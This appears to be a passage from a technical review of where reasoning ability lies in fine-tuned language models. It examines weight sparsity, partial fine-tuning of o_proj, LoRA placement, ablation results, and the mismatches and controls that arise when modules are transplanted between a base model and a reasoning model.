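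How many weights change seems to depend more on the training data than on the algorithm. Mukherjee and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-7B on filtered answers of the kind it already tended to write, and about 91% of its weights stayed the same, even though the training was supervised. They conclude that updates are sparse mainly when the training texts resemble what the model would write on its own. A distilled model has to imitate another model's style as well as learn to solve problems, which may account for much of the change in its weights.

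Weights counted as "unchanged" may have received updates that were lost to rounding, because most of these models store their weights in bfloat16, a 16-bit format with about two to three significant digits. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) explains that reinforcement learning computes updates for nearly all weights, but rounding erases any update smaller than about 1/256 of the weight's value. A weight of 0.02 would have to change by roughly 0.00008 in one step for the stored number to change.

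Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Path Not Taken*, replaced the fixed threshold with one that scales with each weight. Updates from reinforcement learning still looked much sparser than those from supervised training, leaving 36% to 92% of weights unchanged compared with 0.6% to 18.8%. When they raised the learning rate, most of the apparent sparsity disappeared. In the distilled 1.5B model, which Shao and Wu used as the donor in the best-known swap, only 2.8% of weights were unchanged from the base.

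Zhu and colleagues also took five models that other teams had trained from that distilled 1.5B model by reinforcement learning, and checked which weights had changed in layer 13. Although the runs used different data and algorithms, they changed many of the same weights, with an overlap of 0.55 to 0.60 for every type of matrix, compared with 0.37 to 0.47 expected by chance. The chance levels imply that o_proj had the smallest share of changed weights of the seven matrices, about 54% compared with 58% to 64% for the others. So o_proj does not lead on every measure of change. This does not contradict Shao and Wu's distances, because it covers only one layer and counts changed weights without measuring how far they moved.

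In another experiment, Zhu and colleagues rotated the value and output projections of chosen layers in Qwen3-4B-Base so that the rotations canceled out, leaving the layers' computation unchanged. They then trained the model by reinforcement learning and compared which weights changed with those that changed in an ordinary run. The overlap fell to chance in the rotated layers but stayed high in the untouched ones. Which weights change therefore depends on how the pretrained matrices express their computation, and not only on what the model is learning.

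### Training selected modules

Partial fine-tuning measures how much a model can learn when training can change only some of its modules. Shao and Wu started from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, two base models that were already instruction-tuned. They trained each model for five passes over s1K, a set of 1,000 problems with long worked solutions. Training failed to converge unless it also changed the embeddings and the output head, so they trained both in every version, along with the normalization gains.

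At test time, the software added the word "Wait" the first two times a model was about to stop reasoning on a problem, which made it continue. GPQA Diamond, the third benchmark, has 198 difficult science questions. The results for the 32B model were as follows.

| Modules trained, 32B | Trainable weights | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | none | 0.167 | 0.836 | 0.485 |
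| Embeddings and output head | 1.5 billion | 0.200 | 0.756 | 0.444 |
| The same plus o_proj | 3.2 billion | 0.367 | 0.890 | 0.520 |
| The same plus all attention projections | 5.6 billion | 0.300 | 0.886 | 0.525 |
| Everything | 32.8 billion | 0.367 | 0.906 | 0.591 |

The 14B model gave a similar pattern.

| Modules trained, 14B | Trainable weights | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
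| None | none | 0.133 | 0.810 | 0.449 |
| Embeddings and output head | 1.5 billion | 0.133 | 0.722 | 0.414 |
| The same plus o_proj | 2.8 billion | 0.266 | 0.848 | 0.485 |
| The same plus all attention projections | 3.7 billion | 0.233 | 0.854 | 0.490 |
| Everything | 14.7 billion | 0.266 | 0.872 | 0.530 |

These results are better evidence than the swap. With o_proj trainable, the 32B model solved 445 MATH-500 problems, 27 more than before training. A gain that large would arise by chance only about once in a hundred trials. Without o_proj, the same training made the model worse at both sizes. Training o_proj with the embeddings and the head matched full training on AIME. It achieved 77% of full training's gain on MATH-500 at 32B and 61% at 14B, but only 33% and 44% on GPQA Diamond. At 32B, each step was more than three times as fast as in full training. The method works reasonably well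 as a way to train a reasoning model with less compute.

In Shao and Wu's training curves, full training showed signs of overfitting, which they attribute to the feed-forward blocks memorizing the examples, while o_proj training ran more smoothly. They infer that the o_proj version learned to reason and did not just memorize. But a model with a tenth as many trainable weights has less room to memorize, whichever module those weights are in. The fully trained models also scored at least as well on all three benchmarks, so any memorizing did not visibly hurt their performance.

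The larger problem is that o_proj is never tested against an alternative. Each version trains everything that the version above it trains, plus something more. No version trains the feed-forward blocks with attention frozen, or the query, key and value projections with o_proj frozen. The results show that o_proj is a good place to train, but not that it is the best one. Nor does the small effect of adding queries, keys and values prove that these matter less. If training either part of attention is enough to learn the task from the examples, whichever part is added second will seem to contribute nothing.

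### The missing comparison

Ward, Riechers and Shai (2025), in *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals*, come closest to filling the gap. They used the same 32B model and s1K-1.1, a set of 1,000 problems with solutions written by DeepSeek-R1. They trained the model with LoRA, or low-rank adaptation, which freezes each original matrix $W$ and learns a small correction to it, called an adapter:

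$$W' = W + \gamma BA$$

Here $B$ and $A$ are thin matrices that together contain far fewer numbers than $W$, $\gamma$ is a fixed scale, and the rank is the number of columns in $B$. Ward and colleagues used rank 1, the smallest possible, on all seven projection matrices in every layer. Together, the adapters were less than 0.03% of the model's size. After training, the team removed either all the attention adapters or all the feed-forward adapters.

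| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, instruction-tuned | 0.233 | 0.834 | 0.490 |
| All adapters | 0.500 | 0.910 | 0.581 |
| Feed-forward adapters only | 0.367 | 0.900 | 0.515 |
| Attention adapters only | 0.133 | 0.844 | 0.505 |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.600 | 0.922 | 0.591 |

With only the feed-forward adapters, the model kept half of its gain on AIME and 87% of its gain on MATH-500. With only the attention adapters, it fell below the base model on AIME and kept 13% of its gain on MATH-500. It solved 11 AIME problems with the feed-forward adapters and 4 with the attention adapters, a difference that could be chance (p = 0.07), but the MATH-500 gap of 28 problems probably is not (p = 0.01). Removing adapters one at a time gave a similar ranking, with those on the gate projections of the feed-forward blocks having the strongest average effect on the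 model's predictions.

If o_proj dominated reasoning, the attention adapters, which include one for every output projection, should have produced most of the gain. The comparison is somewhat uneven, because the feed-forward adapters have about three times as many parameters. The two sets were also trained together, so each may rely on the other, and attention adapters trained alone would probably have done better. Shao and Wu's results suggest this, since their 32B model learned a good deal with its feed-forward blocks frozen.

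The two experiments are compatible if training uses whatever modules it is allowed to change. Training finds a solution through attention when the feed-forward blocks are frozen, but puts more of the solution in those blocks when every module is trainable. A partial fine-tuning result therefore shows where a sufficient change *can* be made, not where the change lies in a reasoning model trained without such restrictions.

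### Where adapters work best

Many practitioners use LoRA because it takes less compute than full fine-tuning, and they have often compared places to put the adapters. *LoRA Without Regret*, a 2025 article by John Schulman at the AI company Thinking Machines, reports one of the more careful comparisons. Attention-only adapters did clearly worse than feed-forward-only adapters, and adding attention adapters to feed-forward ones brought no benefit. The number of trainable weights did not explain the difference, since in Llama-3.1-8B attention adapters with 0.25 billion weights did worse than feed-forward adapters with 0.24 billion. The same ranking appeared in supervised training on reasoning examples and in reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, with the learning rate tuned separately for each condition.

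Thinking Machines offers an explanation that has nothing to do with reasoning in particular. Early in fine-tuning, the effect of one training example on another depends on the similarity of their gradients, which one can measure as

$$K(i,j)=g_i\cdot g_j$$

where $g_i$ lists how the log-probability of token $i$ responds to each weight. The sum runs over all weights, so the modules with the most weights usually contribute most to it. Adapters on the feed-forward blocks, where most of the weights are, therefore come closest to imitating full training. On this account, feed-forward adapters win because the blocks are big, whatever the task.

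*Reasoning-Preserving Fine-Tuning of Post-RL LLMs with Null-Basis LoRA* (2026) tested adapters on the query, key and value projections alone. With only these, Qwen2.5-3B scored 44.87% on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, compared with 93.69% with the full set of modules. Feed-forward adapters alone came within one point of the full set on average. These tasks were question answering, not long reasoning, but the result suggests that the version Shao and Wu left out, with queries, keys and values trainable and o_proj frozen, might have done badly. That would support o_proj as the best place to train *within attention*, with the feed-forward blocks as the more plausible alternative to it.

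In *Rethinking Adapter Placement*, however, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) found almost no difference between adapting the attention blocks and adapting the feed-forward blocks of LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct. Adapters on all attention blocks averaged 60.2 over seven benchmarks, and adapters on all feed-forward blocks averaged 60.1. A single adapter on the feed-forward down projection in layer 1 scored higher than both, at 63.0. None of these studies trained o_proj alone throughout the network, so how it ranks against other placements is unknown.

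### Why a good place to train need not be where an ability is

Zhang and colleagues chose their single adapter by measuring gradients before training began. For each matrix they averaged the squared size of the gradient $G_i$ over $N$ examples and adjusted for the width of the matrix's input, $d_{\mathrm{in}}$:

$$\mathrm{score}=\frac{s^2 r}{3\,d_{\mathrm{in}}}\cdot\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\lVert G_i\rVert^2$$

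All adapters have the same scale $s$ and rank $r$, so the score ranks matrices by how strong a learning signal an adapter there would receive at the start of training. In Qwen3-8B, the down projection in layer 6, one of 252 matrices, had 15% to 18% of the total score on an instruction-following dataset.

The same down projection in layer 6 scored highest for instruction following, mathematics, code and general instruction data, before the model had learned anything from them. The score evidently reflects how easily a small change to that matrix can steer the rest of the network, rather than whether all these abilities are located there. Shao and Wu's success in training o_proj may have a similar cause, but there is no way to tell without a comparison task other than reasoning.

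A trained module can also work by changing what other modules do. A new o_proj writes different vectors to the residual stream, and the feed-forward blocks then process those vectors using computations they could already perform. *Mechanistic Insights into LoRA* (2026) measures this indirect effect in models with adapters only on the query, key and value projections. In interventions on each block's outputs, the feed-forward blocks accounted for 58.4% of the measured effect and attention for 41.6%, even though no feed-forward weight had changed. The proportions were nearly the same for Chinese text, English text, code and dialogue.

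Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *Where Should LoRA Go?*, describe a case where the most important component is clearly not the best one to train. They studied small models that combine attention with recurrent components, which carry a running summary from one token to the next. Removing the recurrent components from such models makes their text prediction worse by a factor of more than 35,000, compared with about 82 for removing attention. But in Qwen3.5-0.8B, adapters on the recurrent components cut accuracy on grade-school mathematics from 29.7% to 14.8%, while adapters on attention, which holds 4.4% of the weights, raised it to 39.8%. Each figure comes from one training run and at most 256 problems, but the gap is large.

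### Damaging modules in layers 5 to 30

To find out which modules a model needs for conversation, Shao and Wu damaged Qwen2.5-32B by setting all of a module's weights to zero, replacing them with random numbers (mean 0, standard deviation 0.02), or removing whole layers. Damaging the early or late layers always produced nonsense, and damaging a larger number of layers often did too. They therefore restricted the test to layers 5 to 30 of the model's 64, a range they found by trial. They graded the output on the same scale as the swaps, where level I is nonsense, level II is off topic and level III is a fitting reply.

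| Damaged module | Set to zero | Replaced by random numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Query projection | I | I |
| Key projection | I | I |
| Value projection | III | II |
| Output projection | III | III |
| Up projection | I | I |
| Gate projection | I | I |
| Down projection | I | I |

Removing the layers also gave level I. The table covers one conversation, the request for a paragraph about reading books, though Shao and Wu say they saw similar patterns in others. They conclude that queries, keys and the feed-forward blocks are important for conversation, that values play a minor part, and that o_proj seems unimportant.

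The attention equation rules out this reading, because queries and keys can affect the output only through o_proj. When its weight matrix $W_o$ is zero, the attention output is zero whatever the queries, keys and values are. The model stayed fluent with $W_o$ at zero in those 26 layers, so it did not need their queries or keys for this conversation either.

Setting the queries to zero does something else. Every match between a query and a key is then zero, and the softmax turns equal matches into equal proportions. The token at position $i$ receives a plain average of the values from all positions up to its own:

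$$\mathrm{Attn}(x)_i = W_o\left[\frac{1}{i}\sum_{j\le i} W_v x_j\right]$$

Attention still runs, but it delivers the same kind of blurred mixture to every position, and o_proj writes this mixture to the residual stream in 26 successive layers. The later layers therefore receive a misleading signal instead of none. The result shows that wrong attention output can do more harm than no attention output, but it is not evidence about the role of queries in dialogue.

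The same algebra shows that the seven results in the zero column come from only three different models. Zero queries and zero keys both give uniform attention, so those two models are identical. Zero values and a zero output projection both give no attention output, so those two are also identical, and both are fluent. Setting the up, gate or down projection to zero makes the feed-forward block output zero, because the nonlinear function in Qwen models is zero at zero. The column shows that in layers 5 to 30 the model can do without attention in this conversation but not without the feed-forward blocks.

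The random replacements are harder to explain. A random o_proj also writes wrong vectors to the stream, yet the model stayed at level III. One possible explanation, which Shao and Wu do not test, is that random vectors mostly miss the directions that later layers use, whereas an intact o_proj that receives scrambled input writes its errors in exactly those directions. This would fit the lower grades for random queries, keys and values, all of which affect the stream through an intact o_proj.

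Fluency after damage is also weak evidence of what the undamaged model does. *Reversion, Retention, and Semantic Intervention* (2026), a study of weight edits in an image-and-text model, points out that the layers after an edit can compensate for it. In Qwen2.5-32B, 38 layers kept their attention intact and could still pass information between positions. Conversation needs o_proj in at least some layers, because if it were zero in every layer, no information could move between positions and each prediction would depend only on the latest token.

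### The division-of-labor conjecture

Based on the damage results and the earlier tests, Shao and Wu conjecture that a language model divides roughly into the output projections, which mainly handle reasoning, and everything else, which mainly handles conversation. They say the observations supporting this are weaker than those for their main hypothesis. They also conjecture that developers could keep separate sets of output projections for reasoning and for specialist fields, and plug them into the same frozen model as needed. This second conjecture does not depend on the first, and the fine-tuning results give it some support, provided that the embeddings, output head and gains are swapped too.

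Neuropsychologists test claims of this kind by looking for a double dissociation. Damage to one part must impair the first ability but not the second, and damage to another part must do the reverse. The first result alone is not enough, because the first ability may simply be more fragile. Reasoning is likely to be more fragile because it requires longer outputs. If damage gave each token a one-in-a-thousand chance of a fatal error, a 100-token reply would avoid such errors about 90% of the time, but a 10,000-token solution almost never would. Damage to any part of the model could then look like damage to a "reasoning module".

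Shao and Wu's damage test covers only half of what the standard requires, since they did not run it on reasoning.

| Damage in layers 5 to 30 | Conversation | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Output projection | fluent | no test |
| Query, key or feed-forward projections | nonsense | no test |

It would be easy to fill the upper right cell by setting o_proj to zero in the distilled 32B model, which reasons, and running a mathematics benchmark alongside the conversation. This test would still differ from a swap, because zeroing o_proj removes what it learned in both pretraining and reasoning training. Restoring the base model's o_proj would remove only what reasoning training added.

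The lower right cell is a problem for the conjecture itself. These models reason by writing, so a model that produces nonsense cannot produce a correct solution, wherever in the model its reasoning ability is located. It is close to impossible to damage conversation and leave written reasoning intact, so a double dissociation would need a measure of reasoning that does not depend on fluent text.

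## Why transplanted weights may not fit together

A hybrid model may score zero because the transplanted modules lack the ability being tested or because they don't work with the weights around them. Training adjusted the donor's matrices together, so a swap separates matrices that had adapted to one another. A higher score can also mislead, because some changes help a model regardless of what they contain. Experimenters can test each of these explanations, usually with little compute.

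### Value and output projections

For a given attention pattern, a head's output depends only on the product of its value projection $W_v$ and its part of the output projection $W_o$, because nothing nonlinear happens between them. As Li and Shen (2026), in *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers*, set out, multiplying the value projection by any invertible matrix $M$ and the output projection by its inverse changes nothing:

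$$(W_o M^{-1})(M W_v) = W_o W_v$$

Suppose that an attention head's value and output matrices are single numbers. A base model with value 2 and output 3 multiplies its signal by 6, and so does a donor with value 1 and output 6. But a hybrid with the base's value and the donor's output multiplies the signal by 12, twice as much as either original model, and the opposite hybrid multiplies it by 3, half as much. If both hybrids failed, an experimenter would conclude that both parts were necessary, although training had not changed what the head does.

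For real matrices, write the donor's weights as the base's plus a change. The product then changes by three terms:

$$(W_o+\Delta W_o)(W_v+\Delta W_v)-W_oW_v=\Delta W_o W_v+W_o\Delta W_v+\Delta W_o\Delta W_v$$

Swapping o_proj alone transfers only $\Delta W_o W_v$. Swapping the value projection alone transfers only $W_o\Delta W_v$, and the term $\Delta W_o\Delta W_v$ appears only when both matrices are swapped. In the example, the three terms are 6, −3 and −3, which cancel in the donor, but the o_proj hybrid receives only the 6. Real matrices can also rotate or mix the coordinates of the value vectors, in which case the donor's output projection would receive inputs with the wrong mixture of coordinates as well as the wrong scale.

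Two of the three hybrids that Shao and Wu built at 1.5B separate the donor's value projections from its output projections. One took the output projections without the values, and another took the queries, keys and values without the output projections. The obvious control is to move the values and output projections together, which adds only 11 million weights to the output-projection swap. A clear change in the score would show that the missing terms mattered.

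An experimenter can also calculate the three terms directly to see how much of the full change the swap produces. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (Theus, Cabodi and colleagues, 2025) compares attention heads by the products of their matrices rather than by single matrices. The same method would improve on Shao and Wu's weight distances, because in the one-number example the output weight moves by 3 while the head's behavior does not change.

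### How far fine-tuning drifts

Fine-tuned models may drift little in this way. Marcotte, Gribonval and Peyré (2025), in *Transformative or Conservative?*, studied training that follows the gradient in infinitely small steps. They proved that for each head the quantity

$$W_vW_v^\top-W_o^\top W_o$$

then stays constant. With single numbers, this is the square of the value weight minus the square of the output weight. It equals −5 for the base model above and −35 for the donor, so training of this kind could never turn one into the other. Ordinary stochastic gradient descent takes finite steps, and Marcotte and colleagues show that the quantity then drifts by an amount that grows with the number of steps and the square of their size. Fine-tuning usually takes small steps, which should keep the drift small.

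However, developers usually train language models with Adam, an optimizer that scales each weight's step separately. For a simplified version of Adam, Marcotte and colleagues found no conserved quantity except when every matrix is a single number. Under the theory, large drift in the distilled pairs is therefore less likely but still possible.

Even with no drift, an o_proj swap still omits the two terms that contain $\Delta W_v$. These terms may hold part of what the donor learned, in which case the swap would understate the contribution of attention.

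Feed-forward weights can also change without affecting the block's output. For example, doubling a neuron's weights in the up projection and halving them in the down projection leaves the output the same. Swapping only the down projection could therefore cause the same problem. But Shao and Wu moved whole feed-forward blocks, which keeps these matrices together, so this problem can't explain why their feed-forward hybrid collapsed.

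### Normalization gains

A normalization gain multiplies the residual stream just before a projection, so the strength of the signal depends on the product of the gain and the projection's weight. Suppose the base has a gain of 1 and a weight of 2, for a strength of 2, and the donor has a gain of 2 and a weight of 1.5, for a strength of 3. A hybrid with the donor's weight and the base's gain has a strength of 1.5, which is lower than the base's even though training raised it.

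A mismatch in the normalization gains reaches the output projection through the values, since that projection does not read the normalized stream directly. The combined product is $W_o W_v\,\mathrm{diag}(g)$, and if all three factors differ between the models, the difference has seven terms. Swapping o_proj transfers one of them. When that swap failed at 7B, Shao and Wu also copied the gains, which brings the total to three. The other four all involve the change in $W_v$. Copying the gains also alters the input to the query, key, gate and up projections, which still had the base model's weights in that hybrid. The attempted repair could therefore have fixed one mismatch while creating several others.

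A cleaner repair uses the fact that a gain folds exactly into the next matrix, which Li and Shen use to remove gains from their models altogether. If the donor's matrix is $W_D$ and the two gains are $g_D$ and $g_R$, the experimenter transplants

$$W' = W_D\,\mathrm{diag}(g_D/g_R)$$

When applied after the recipient's gain, this matrix produces exactly the same output from a given residual stream as the donor's matrix did after the donor's gain. No other module's input changes directly. The method requires no training, but it works only if none of the recipient's gains is zero.

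The two models' stream vectors may also differ in length, a mismatch that normalization can hide. Because normalization divides out the length, a model could make all its stream vectors 50% longer and still compute the same answers. The matrices that write to the stream, o_proj and the down projection, would have to be 50% larger. In a recipient with shorter stream vectors, such an o_proj would have too much influence on everything above it. Comparing the typical length of the stream vectors, and of each block's addition to them, in the hybrid and both parents would reveal the problem.

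### Biases, embeddings and prompts

The Qwen2.5 models behind the 1.5B and 7B pairs add a bias $b_v$ to the values. Attention proportions sum to one, so averaging the values leaves this bias unchanged, and the block adds the same vector, $W_o b_v$, at every position. After an o_proj swap, the donor's $W_o$ multiplies the base's $b_v$, so each layer adds a constant vector that neither original model adds. Moving the value projection and its bias along with o_proj removes this error too.

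Tied embeddings seem especially sensitive to partial changes. In *Layer-wise Linear Mode Connectivity*, Adilova, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2023) trained small 12-layer language models and averaged the weights of two models one layer at a time. Averaging a single layer usually did no harm. But when the first and last layers shared weights, averaging the last layer did as much damage as averaging the whole network. The 1.5B recipient also shares its embedding and output weights. Before the swap, the experimenter can give it two separate copies of the matrix, which doesn't change its answers, and then replace one copy without the other.

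Chat templates also depend on embeddings because they use special marker tokens. A hybrid with the base's embeddings may have no useful vector for a marker that only the donor's training used. The control is to test both parents and every hybrid with each prompt format. Shao and Wu's five models and two prompt formats would require ten sets of results. An experimenter who reports only each model's better format should choose it using separate problems, because choosing it on the test itself would inflate the scores.

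### The straight path between two models

Researchers who merge models have a general test of whether two sets of weights are compatible. They mix the weights in every proportion and check whether performance holds up along the way. If it does, the models have linear mode connectivity. Theus and colleagues measure failure as a barrier, the amount by which the mixture's loss exceeds the corresponding mixture of the parents' losses:

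$$\mathcal{B}_\alpha = \mathcal{L}(\alpha\theta_D+(1-\alpha)\theta_R)-\left[\alpha\mathcal{L}(\theta_D)+(1-\alpha)\mathcal{L}(\theta_R)\right]$$

Here $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss, or prediction error, and $\alpha$ is the donor's share. A barrier near zero for every $\alpha$ means the path is safe.

Models with separate origins usually fail this test badly. Li and Shen mixed independently trained versions of Pythia, a family of open language models, and measured a barrier of 4.60 at 1 billion weights. A barrier that high cuts the probability the model gives the correct next token by a factor of about 100. The barrier fell to 0.23 after they aligned the two models with transformations that leave each one's behavior unchanged, so most of it came from the models representing similar computations differently. In the 160-million-weight models, the remaining barrier doubled from 0.18 to 0.37 when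 they left out the alignment of values and outputs, but didn't change when they left out the alignment of queries and keys.

Models fine-tuned from one ancestor start from the same weights and usually mix well. *The Thinking Spectrum* (2025) merged the direct-answer and thinking versions of Alibaba's Qwen3 in many proportions and found none at which the merged model broke down. Accuracy and answer length changed slowly while the thinking model's share was small, so the effects of the weight changes evidently do not add up, even in a pair that mixes well.

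In a more direct test, Nikolich, Kiselev and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned an instruction-tuned Qwen3-4B on mathematical solutions, changing only its attention projections (*Weight-Space Geometry of Offline Reasoning Training*). Two runs that differed only in their random seed produced weight changes with a cosine similarity of at most 0.36, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. An equal mix of the two had a loss only 0.004 higher. Starting from the same model can therefore keep fine-tuned models compatible even when training moves their weights in quite different directions.

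A shared base model does not guarantee that transplanted weights will fit together. Nikolich and colleagues report a sharp loss barrier on the path to a model trained by direct preference optimization, a method that learns from pairs of better and worse answers. The evidence is weak, because they measured the loss on the final answer placed directly after the question, with no working in between. This penalizes models that work through a problem before answering. The preference-trained model had the highest loss even though it solved the most problems.

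A swap is also a harsher test than a mixture. Mixing moves every weight part of the way, whereas a swap moves some weights all the way and leaves the rest unchanged. In the one-number example, the worst mixture has value 1.5 and output 4.5, which makes the signal 12.5% too strong. One hybrid makes it 100% too strong, and the other makes it 50% too weak. A low barrier therefore shows that a pair is broadly compatible, but not that a particular hybrid will work.

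Small mismatches may also accumulate. Adilova and colleagues found that image classifiers still worked after averaging in any single layer, even when averaging the whole network ruined them. The damage appeared when they averaged groups of middle layers. Moving a matrix in all 28 layers of a 1.5B model creates 28 chances for a poor fit, so a result for one layer is weak evidence about a swap in every layer.

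### Errors over long answers

Poor fit, like deliberate damage, can spoil long solutions while leaving short replies intact. If each token has a probability $p$ of derailing the text beyond recovery, an answer of $n$ tokens survives with probability

$$(1-p)^n$$

With a 1 in 10,000 chance per token, about 95% of 500-token replies survive but only 37% of 10,000-token solutions.

Hu and colleagues' 7B hybrid, which combined the donor's attention with the base's feed-forward blocks, derailed at a higher rate than that. They cut off any response that became repetitive and measured its length up to the cut, so dividing the share of derailed responses by the mean length gives a rate per token. AMC 2023 in the table is a US mathematics competition that is easier than the AIME.

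| Test | Derailed responses | Mean tokens | Derailments per 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 44.3% | 1,677 | 2.6 |
| AMC 2023 | 31.0% | 1,178 | 2.6 |
| MATH-500 | 21.8% | 999 | 2.2 |
| GPQA Diamond | 29.3% | 1,094 | 2.7 |

The rate is nearly the same on all four tests, although AIME problems are much harder than those in MATH-500. Hu and colleagues suspect that derailment is more common on hard questions, but the longer answers could account for most of the difference. No more than 0.8% of the donor's responses derailed on any test.

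The donor's AIME solutions average about 13,000 tokens. At the hybrid's derailment rate, only about 3% of solutions that long would finish, so even a hybrid with all of the donor's skill would have scored close to zero. But derailment only partly explains the hybrid's poor reasoning. More than half of its AIME responses ended without derailing, and the overall mean implies that these averaged at most about 3,000 tokens. This suggests that the hybrid usually would not have reasoned at length even if it had never derailed.

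One way to separate the two causes is to ask the hybrid for a long text that needs no reasoning, such as a 10,000-token story. If it derails there as often as it does in mathematics, its problem is producing long text. Another way is to have the hybrid predict each next token in text the donor wrote, so that its own mistakes cannot build up. Hu and colleagues did this with 5 million tokens. The base model's top choice differed from the donor's 39.2% of the time, and the hybrid's differed from the donor's 28.5% of the time, so a large gap remained between the hybrid and the donor even without accumulated errors.

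### Matching swaps for size

Larger swaps can do more harm, and the feed-forward blocks are by far the largest module. In the 1.5B model, each feed-forward neuron has 4,608 weights across the gate, up and down projections, so moving 512 of the 8,960 neurons in every layer transfers exactly as many weights as moving all of o_proj. If hybrids with 512 randomly chosen neurons per layer stayed coherent, the collapse of the full feed-forward hybrid would be weak evidence about what those blocks do.

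Ranking swaps by distance moved instead of number of weights changed can reverse their order. In Shao and Wu's 32B pair, o_proj moved at least twice as far as any other type of matrix. Even if each of the three feed-forward matrices moved half as far as o_proj, the most this allows, their combined distance would be only 87% of o_proj's. Swapping the feed-forward blocks would therefore move the model a shorter distance than swapping o_proj, despite changing about sixteen times as many weights.

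*Layer-wise Swapping for Generalizable Multilingual Safety* (Shin and Hwang, 2026) uses a third measure, the length of a module's weight change divided by the length of its original weights. None of the three is right for every purpose, because none measures how strongly the change affects the model's output. It would be more practical to choose swaps that do equal damage to predictions on ordinary text and then compare their effects on reasoning.

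*GRIP* needs the same check. It reports that feed-forward blocks affect accuracy more than attention does, based on shifting all the weights of each kind. The feed-forward blocks may have had the larger effect partly because they contain more weights.

### Random and shuffled changes

Size-matched swaps still don't show whether an arbitrary change of the same size would have had the same effect. This matters most when a hybrid improves. *Recoverable but Not Stationary* (2026) compared steering vectors, which researchers add to a model's internal activity to improve it at a task, with random vectors of the same length. The steering vectors beat the best random ones in only 9 of 14 combinations of model and task. Without the random vectors, an experimenter could have counted the other five as successes too.

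The image-classifier experiments in *BUMP* (Kiss, Muntag et al., 2026) are a good model for such controls. Mixing about 10% of a second network into a first, after aligning the two, raised accuracy by 0.18 percentage points on average. Two controls tested whether any small disturbance would do this. Moving the first network the same distance in a random direction did not improve accuracy. Keeping the size of every weight's change but reversing its sign at random lowered accuracy by 0.08 points. The gain therefore depended on moving toward another trained network.

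The sign reversal is easy to adapt to module swaps. In the notation used for hybrids above, it gives

$$\theta = \theta_R + s\odot m_S\odot(\theta_D-\theta_R)$$

where each entry of $s$ is +1 or −1 with equal probability. Applied to o_proj, this preserves the distances that Shao and Wu measured while destroying whatever pattern the donor learned. If the altered hybrid also solved six AIME problems, the donor's reasoning could hardly be the cause. The test is less conclusive if the altered hybrid collapses, because random signs spread a change over many directions and may make it more disruptive than the original. Rotating the whole weight difference at random would keep both its length and how concentrated it is.

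Scaling the weight difference between the base and the donor can also test whether the weights fit. If the feed-forward hybrid recovers when its weights move only halfway to the donor's, the full swap probably failed because the weights did not fit, and its score of zero is not evidence about their function. For o_proj, researchers can also multiply the base's own output projections by a constant to make them as large as the donor's. Any gain from that would come from larger attention outputs, not from the donor's training.

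A module swap needs more than one random control, because a single control doesn't show how much random results vary. *DV-Lens* (2026) edits selected columns of weight matrices to alter a model's output, and it compares every edit with random columns of nearly the same length. The selected columns succeeded 30.82% of the time and the random ones 3.13%. That difference is large, but each comparison used only one random draw. *Understanding Knowledge Transfer Mechanism in Heterogeneous MLLM Fusion* (2026), which transfers weights between models that process both images and text, repeated its random control with five seeds. For a module swap, 19 draws would be a reasonable minimum, because a real swap that was no better than a random one would have only a 1 in 20 chance of beating all of them.

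### Other donors and light refitting

The most informative control is a donor trained from the same base on something else, because random changes differ from trained ones in many ways. If the output projections of a model fine-tuned only on dialogue also raised the AIME score, the gain would reflect fine-tuning in general. Shin and Hwang showed that such donors are practical to build. They fine-tuned copies of one base model separately on safety data and on individual languages, then exchanged attention and feed-forward modules between them.

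The control donor's weights also need to have changed by about as much as the reasoning donor's, which may require scaling the change. Nikolich and colleagues found that supervised training changed the weights almost ten times as much as reinforcement learning did at similar learning rates. A dialogue donor whose weights had barely changed would leave the recipient nearly unchanged, which would make the reasoning donor's effect seem specific to reasoning.

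If a hybrid still fails, a small amount of training can test whether poor fit is the cause. *Language, Not Code Abstraction* (2026), which compares language models with recordings of brain activity, explains that without a trained connecting layer, a transplant may fail either because the transplanted part lacks the information or because the recipient cannot read it. Refitting only the normalization gains is a light version of such a layer. The 1.5B model has only 87,552 of these gains, and refitting them leaves the transplanted matrices unchanged. Hu and colleagues refitted the gains of their 7B hybrid on 1 million tokens, with almost no effect on its average accuracy.

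Refitting may itself teach the ability that the swap was meant to transfer. Hu and colleagues cite earlier work that drew reasoning out of base models by training only bias vectors, which are about as few as the gains. The refitting text should therefore contain no worked solutions, and the unmodified base model should receive the same refitting. Only improvement beyond the base model's would then count in favor of the transplanted weights.

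## Exchanging attention and feed-forward blocks

Swapping whole blocks avoids some of the mismatches described in the previous section, because matrices that work as a pair, such as the value and output projections, move together. Each of the two kinds of block can come from either model, which gives only four combinations, so all of them can be tested. As of December 2026, no one appears to have published results for all four with a reasoning model and its base, but separate experiments have tested some of them.

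### Restoring the base model's feed-forward blocks

Hu and colleagues wanted to study how reasoning training changes the feed-forward blocks, but first had to rule out that changes elsewhere in the network alone produced the reasoning. As a control, they built their 7B hybrid by putting the base model's feed-forward blocks into the reasoning model. These blocks hold about three-quarters of the model's 7.6 billion weights. The team also tried refitting the hybrid's normalization gains and adding worked examples to the prompt, in case the unmodified hybrid was underperforming for a trivial reason.

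| Version of the hybrid | AIME 2025 | AMC 2023 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | Average | Mean tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 5.0% | 35.5% | 56.0% | 21.2% | 29.4% | 1,237 |
| Refitted gains | 6.7% | 34.5% | 53.8% | 24.6% | 29.9% | 1,239 |
| Worked examples, temperature 0 | 0.0% | 7.5% | 32.2% | 19.2% | 14.7% | 387 |
| Worked examples, temperature 0.7 | 0.0% | 12.5% | 29.4% | 23.1% | 16.3% | 382 |

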